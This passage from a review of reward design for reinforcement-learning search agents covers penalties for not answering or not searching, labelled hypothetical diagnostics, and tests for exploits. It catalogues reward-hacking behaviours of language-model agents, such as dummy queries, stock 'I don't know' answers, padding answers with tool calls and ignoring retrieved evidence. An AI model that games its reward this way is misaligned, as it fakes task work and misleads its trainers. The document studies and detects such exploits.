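The simplest changes need no new data or reward. Xu and colleagues compared two prompts that both allow unlimited searches. The original prompt requires the agent to "conduct reasoning" whenever it receives new information, while the shorter one asks only for searches and an answer. Removing the reasoning requirement prevented the runaway build-up of reasoning tags and raised average accuracy by 1.9 points at 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on Bamboogle, but fell by 2.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.7 on MuSiQue, where questions also need several pieces of evidence.

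The choice of algorithm affected how often the agent searched. Xu and colleagues trained the 7B model with the shorter prompt and an exact-match reward, so these runs contained no reward or penalty for searching:

| Algorithm | Average exact match | Searches, single-hop | Searches, multi-hop | Searches, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 1.02 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
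| GRPO | 0.433 | 1.03 | 1.84 | 1.44 |

The PPO agent searched about twice on every kind of question. The second search brought no benefit on single-hop questions, where the REINFORCE agent reached the same accuracy (0.520) with half as many searches. The REINFORCE and GRPO agents both searched more when a question had more parts, which is what the question-dependent charge in SAAS is meant to achieve.

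GRPO was the least stable of the three in training, but its final score was higher than PPO's. If runs collapse under GRPO, switching to REINFORCE may be simpler than adding a penalty.

### How the designs compare

None of the other studies trained an agent with F1+ for comparison, and they used different models, questions and measures of accuracy. They also used GRPO or a closely related algorithm, whereas Xu and colleagues tested F1+ with PPO and REINFORCE. Their scores therefore don't show how the designs rank against the penalties. The closest alternatives to penalizing silence are a simpler prompt, a longer context, or the compulsory answers with separate confidence reports that Che and colleagues tested.

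The table marks an exploit as observed if someone has seen it in training, and as possible if it follows only from the reward.

| Design | What it requires | Failure it treats | Exploit or side effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-action penalties (Xu and colleagues) | a program that detects searches and answers | silence and skipped searches | dummy queries; "I don't know" as a stock answer (possible) | one study at two model sizes, with both penalties together |
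| Outcome gating (*LexiHorizon*) | some successful attempts | too little searching | padding right answers with extra calls (possible) | one model; no run without the bonus |
| Question-dependent charges (Tang and colleagues) | extra attempts with search switched off | unneeded searches | a slightly incomplete answer that avoids the charge (possible) | two model sizes; components tested at 3B |
| Separate stages (*Beyond Outcome Reward*) | a well-timed switch between stages | missing, repeated and invalid searches | neglect of the answer in stage 1 (observed) | two model sizes; variants tested at 3B |
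| Retrieval credit (Huang and colleagues) | supporting passages for every training question | good searches that earn nothing | finding evidence without using it (possible) | one 4B model, with a shuffled control |
| Fading search reward (Li and colleagues) | a rule for counting distinct queries | giving up on hard questions | varied but irrelevant queries (possible) | complete method at three sizes; fading not tested separately |
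| Warm start (Zhang and colleagues) | thousands of examples with many tool calls | abandoned or superficial tool use | poor results when few calls are available (observed) | mathematics with code, not search |
| Simpler prompt, REINFORCE (Xu and colleagues) | a new training run | runaway reasoning tags; unstable training | no added reward to exploit | prompts and algorithms compared at two model sizes |

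## How can a designer size and test a penalty?

Before choosing a penalty, a designer needs to know why the agent stopped acting, because several unrelated faults can have the same effect on the overall score. In a hypothetical training run, a search agent trains on F1, and its answer rate falls from 0.96 to 0.61 between steps 200 and 400. Accuracy on the questions it answers stays at 0.42, so overall accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.26. Researchers have tried parts of the procedure below on other agents, but no one has tested F1+ with all of it.

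### Why are the answers missing?

A drop in training reward may come from faulty measurement or faulty software. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, diagnoses a run whose training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in 29 steps. The score on held-out tasks also fell, which ruled out an error in the training metric. Setup failures affected at most 1.6% of rollouts, too few to explain the collapse.

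The designer can then sort the unanswered rollouts by how they ended. These are invented counts per 1,000 rollouts:

| What the unanswered rollout shows | Step 200 | Step 400 | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle turns, with neither a query nor an answer | 5 | 310 | no-answer penalty |
| An answer with broken or missing tags | 10 | 25 | practice with the format |
| Useful work until the token or turn limit | 15 | 30 | higher limit |
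| An admission of ignorance outside the tags | 5 | 20 | separate score for abstaining |
| A search engine error | 5 | 5 | repair of the tool |

Idle turns account for 305 of the 350 additional unanswered rollouts, so this is mainly answer avoidance. If the third row had grown instead, the designer would need to check what the agent was doing in those rollouts. *SearchArt* (2026) found that many overlong rollouts came from repetitive searches that returned little useful information, and a higher limit would only allow more of those searches. *ModalSearcher* (2026), which trains an agent to search across text and images, logs both the share of rollouts that hit the turn limit and the number of repeated searches.

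Lost ability should lower accuracy on answered questions, but that figure can mislead because the agent may have stopped answering the hard ones. *PRIOR* (2026) gives a similar warning about accuracy on rollouts that use tools, since different models use them on different questions. A better check is to add an opening answer tag to each silent rollout and let the model complete it, much as Che and colleagues forced their collapsed model to answer. If 38% of the forced answers are right, answering in the silent rollouts would add about 0.39 × 0.38 = 0.15 to total accuracy, enough to bring it back to 0.40. If only 5% are right, a penalty could recover little accuracy.

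Sun and colleagues rescored failed attempts with a more lenient program to find correct answers that had been rejected for their formatting. The program accepts, for example, an unclosed answer tag or a last line that starts with "Final answer:". One untrained team of agents gave no valid answer in 2,664 of 20,000 attempts, and the lenient program found correct answers in only five of those. Formatting mattered far more for Ahmadi and colleagues' mathematics model.

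Designers should log the search rate separately. Sun and colleagues also trained the searching members of a team on whether the final answer was right, and tested them on the same 1,000 questions during training. The last column divides exact match by the share of attempts with an answer.

| Step | No search | Gave an answer | Exact match | Exact match when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% | 39% |
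| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% | 52% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% | 22% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% | 19% |

A designer who watched only the answer rate would have seen a recovery at step 400, even though the team had stopped searching. The trained team ran no searches in testing but still wrote search reports in 99.5% of its attempts. A no-answer penalty would rarely have applied.

### What counts as a search or an answer?

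Published definitions of a tool call agree that some attempts should not count. *PRIOR*, whose model uses tools to inspect images, counts a call only if the software tried to execute it, which excludes malformed calls and invented tool names. *Beyond Outcome Reward* also treats queries containing only spaces or punctuation as invalid. Sun and colleagues count non-empty queries and, separately, searches that return passages.

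The invented run could use these rules:

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Executed query that contains words | a search, even if it finds nothing |
| Blank or malformed query | not a search |
| Repeated query | one search in total |
| Search engine down | rollout removed from training |
| Question the model reliably answers from memory | no-search penalty waived |
| Text between answer tags | an answer |
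| "I don't know", inside or outside the tags | an abstention, with its own score |
| Empty or missing answer tags | no answer |

A search that finds nothing still counts as a search, because the agent can't control gaps in the corpus. To decide which questions need no search, the designer can use attempts to answer them with the search engine off, as both Yan and colleagues and Tang and colleagues did.

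Removing rollouts from training is risky, as Cursor's experience with broken tool calls showed, so the designer should remove a rollout only if the search engine's own log records a failure. When the agent causes the error, *ModalSearcher* instead ends the rollout with a reward of 0.1. But it also gives 0.1 for a properly formatted wrong answer, so a broken call doesn't lower the agent's reward on a question it would get wrong.

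Cut-off rollouts pose a similar problem. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) left rollouts that exceeded their budget out of the advantage calculation, because tool use makes rollouts longer and treating the cut-off ones as failures would discourage it. That exemption could defeat a no-answer penalty, since in a Search-R1 loop every rollout that never answers runs until it reaches a limit and would therefore escape the penalty. It seems safer to raise the limits until few working rollouts reach them and then penalise every rollout without an answer, though this advice rests on reasoning alone. Xu and colleagues allowed 500 tokens for responses, which leaves little room for a long attempt.

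### Choosing α and β

The no-search penalty makes searching worthwhile whenever searching lowers expected F1 by less than α. The designer can therefore set α to the largest loss they would accept on a question that needs no search. They can measure the actual losses by running the agent on held-out questions with the search engine on and off. Suppose searching lowers F1 by 0.03 on the questions where it hurts, and the designer would accept a loss of 0.05. Any α between those values makes searching the agent's best choice on those questions while staying within the limit. If the losses were larger than 0.05, no acceptable α would be enough. In the invented run the agent still searches, so α can start at zero.

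For β, the designer starts from the chance of being right, t, above which the agent should answer. If a wrong answer earns −λ and both silence and "I don't know" earn −β, rearranging the answering threshold gives

β = λ − (1 + λ)t

With λ = 0.5 and t = 0.3, β is 0.05. Under F1+, λ is 0 and no positive β gives a threshold above zero, so β affects only how strongly training pushes the agent to answer. In the invented run, β = 0.1 would raise an answer's advantage over silence from about 0.42 to 0.52, which would strengthen the average push under PPO or REINFORCE by about a quarter.

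The rules in the table score abstention separately, so λ is calculated differently. If "I don't know" scores 0, then λ = t / (1 − t). For t = 0.25, a wrong answer scores −0.33, and silence can score slightly lower, say −0.43. The model's average accuracy of about 0.40 is above 0.25, so the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues described should not begin.

Under GRPO, these choices may make little difference. When a group has no right answer, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, and such groups can be common. *TRCA* (2026) reports that early in training on household and shopping tasks, 85.6% of groups of eight contained no success. Before training, a designer can sample some groups and count those in which rewards differ only because of the penalty. If many do, the designer can drop the division, as *EchoSpec* did. The designer can also repeat a short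 run with β ten times smaller, though this check rests on reasoning alone. If the answer rate recovers just as fast, β isn't controlling the strength of the penalty.

### The trial

A full trial would train agents with neither penalty, with each one alone and with both. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) shows why it helps to test the terms of a reward separately. It retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of five reward terms set to zero in turn. Removing the term for correct tool arguments lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised the score on another.

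The invented trial might produce these averages:

| Penalties | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| No-search only | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| No-answer only | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Here the no-search penalty is unnecessary. If accuracy when answering had been 0.27 in the third row, overall accuracy would still be 0.26, and the no-answer penalty would only have turned blanks into wrong answers. Neither penalty is needed if the agent keeps answering without them on every seed, or if a simpler change, such as training on exact match, works equally well. That change is worth testing in a separate run of the trial.

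The runs must be long enough for a collapse to appear. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) reports ten training runs of Search-R1. The score had dropped to near zero for good in one run by step 200, in seven by step 500 and in nine by step 1,000. At those rates, three runs of 200 steps would have a 73% chance of showing no collapse, and the designer might conclude that the agent needed no remedy. With runs of 500 steps, the chance would be about 3%.

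More seeds also help rule out luck. Suppose three runs without a penalty collapse and three runs with one survive. If the penalty had no effect and three of the six runs were bound to collapse, this split would occur by chance one time in 20. With five runs on each side and five collapses, the equivalent split would occur one time in 252. But running five seeds for each of four designs at two model sizes takes 40 runs, so it makes sense to test the unpenalised design first and stop if it is stable.

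Small test sets add noise too. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test set grew to 500. At an accuracy of 0.42, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

A decline in tool use doesn't by itself justify a penalty. Kim and colleagues trained a visual agent on spatial questions with a tool for zooming in on part of an image:

| Training | Final tool use | Accuracy |
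|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for right answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Extra term that kept the agent's output varied | about 3% | 62.9% |

The bonus raised tool use from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with training on correct answers, and on a second benchmark the bonus lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.5%. The best agent hardly used the tool by the end, but the extra term did not help when Kim and colleagues banned the tool from the start. They conclude that early practice with the tool mattered more than using it often. A search agent trained on questions it can learn to answer from memory might behave the same way.

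### Testing for exploits

The designer should run each test on agents trained with and without the penalty, because an outcome reward alone can produce the same faults.

| Test | Sign of trouble | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or empty the retrieved passages | answers stay the same on questions the model can't answer from memory | adapted from *Proof-of-Use* |
| Add a useless tool | accuracy falls | tried in *Proof-of-Use* |
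| Ask unanswerable questions | the penalised agent abstains less and invents more answers | similar tests on other search agents |
| Ask questions the model already knows | more searches, with no gain or a loss in accuracy | similar test with a vision tool |
| Read a sample of rollouts | queries unrelated to the question, or answers unrelated to the passages | similar review of engineering agents |

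*Proof-of-Use* tested the agent's verdict on its evidence. A designer can instead test the final answer by letting the agent finish from the altered passages, with random sampling switched off, and checking whether the answer changes. If the model already knows the answer, an unchanged answer may only mean that it sensibly ignored bad evidence. On questions it can't already answer, an agent that never reads the passages will tend to repeat the same wrong answer. This use of the final answer is supported only by reasoning, not by experiments.

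When *Proof-of-Use* added an irrelevant tool, DeepResearcher's scores on two sets of biomedical questions fell by 7.1 and 4.5 points, while the agent trained to react to its evidence lost only 1.7 and 0.4 points.

The training data can supply questions for two of the other tests. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* compared the documents needed for 9,000 training questions with the usual copy of Wikipedia, and found that 3,321 questions lacked evidence. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, including 831 that it answered correctly in every rollout. Those 831 are good candidates for questions the model already knows, while the 1,624 it never answered correctly are better candidates for the unanswerable set.

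The average effect of searching can hide harm on known questions. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the errors that a tool call corrects from the right answers that it makes wrong. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both. For a search agent, the designer can compare the loss from searching on known questions with α. If the loss is larger, the agent is searching even where the penalty doesn't make it worthwhile.

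Reading rollouts works best with a fixed set of questions. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, reviewers who did not know the model or its score examined 363 trials that used the web. For each retrieval, they noted whether the agent had already planned the idea, whether the idea also appeared in the same model's offline runs, and whether it reached the final product. Retrieved material changed the product in 30% of trials. Of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a product, 132 also appeared in the model's offline runs, so a search may add little even when it visibly shapes the result.

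To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of rollouts, a reader needs to check 59 chosen at random. Some cases are easy to miss. For example, *Plan Before Search* (2026) describes correctly formatted rollouts whose reasoning is unrelated to the retrieved evidence. If an agent writes no reasoning, only the passage test can reveal this.

An automated reviewer can cover more rollouts. *SearchArt* accepts a new version of its reviewer only if it catches at least 95% of known hacking cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean ones. Those limits still allow many false alarms when hacking is rare. If 100 of 10,000 rollouts involve hacking, a reviewer at those limits flags 95 of them and 495 clean ones, so a person should check the flagged cases before anyone changes the reward.

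### Removing the penalty

If the penalty was needed only while the agent was learning, the agent should keep acting without it. To test this, the designer can continue training two copies of one saved model, one with the penalty and one without, for at least the 200 steps that the original decline took. If the answer rate stays near 0.97 in both, the designer can remove the penalty. If it falls again in the copy without the penalty, the original cause is still present. No one has reported this test for F1+.

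Results from vision tools suggest that a model can keep a habit after the reward for it ends. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model for using image tools accurately, for example by zooming in on the right object, and then only for correct answers and format. The model went on making about 3 to 5 calls per question, while one trained on answers from the start stayed near one call. But the first-stage reward trained the model to use the tools well, which a no-search penalty does not do. When Dong and colleagues gave credit for the best call anywhere in a rollout, whether or not the answer relied on it, the model made many redundant calls.

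Kim and colleagues saw the opposite result. Their agent could already use its tool but largely stopped using it when only correct answers earned reward. The results may differ because tools helped more in Dong and colleagues' tasks, which included rotated documents and small details in large images. Both are hard to read without tools.

Under GRPO, normalisation can cancel the effect of gradually reducing β, as with the fading reward in *SE-Search*. The designer could instead keep β fixed and drop the penalty for a quarter of the questions, then half, then all of them, though this schedule is based only on reasoning.

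A designer can also test for empty searches by removing the no-search penalty. If the search rate then falls from 100% to 70% and accuracy stays the same, the agent was probably making many of the dropped searches only to avoid the penalty.
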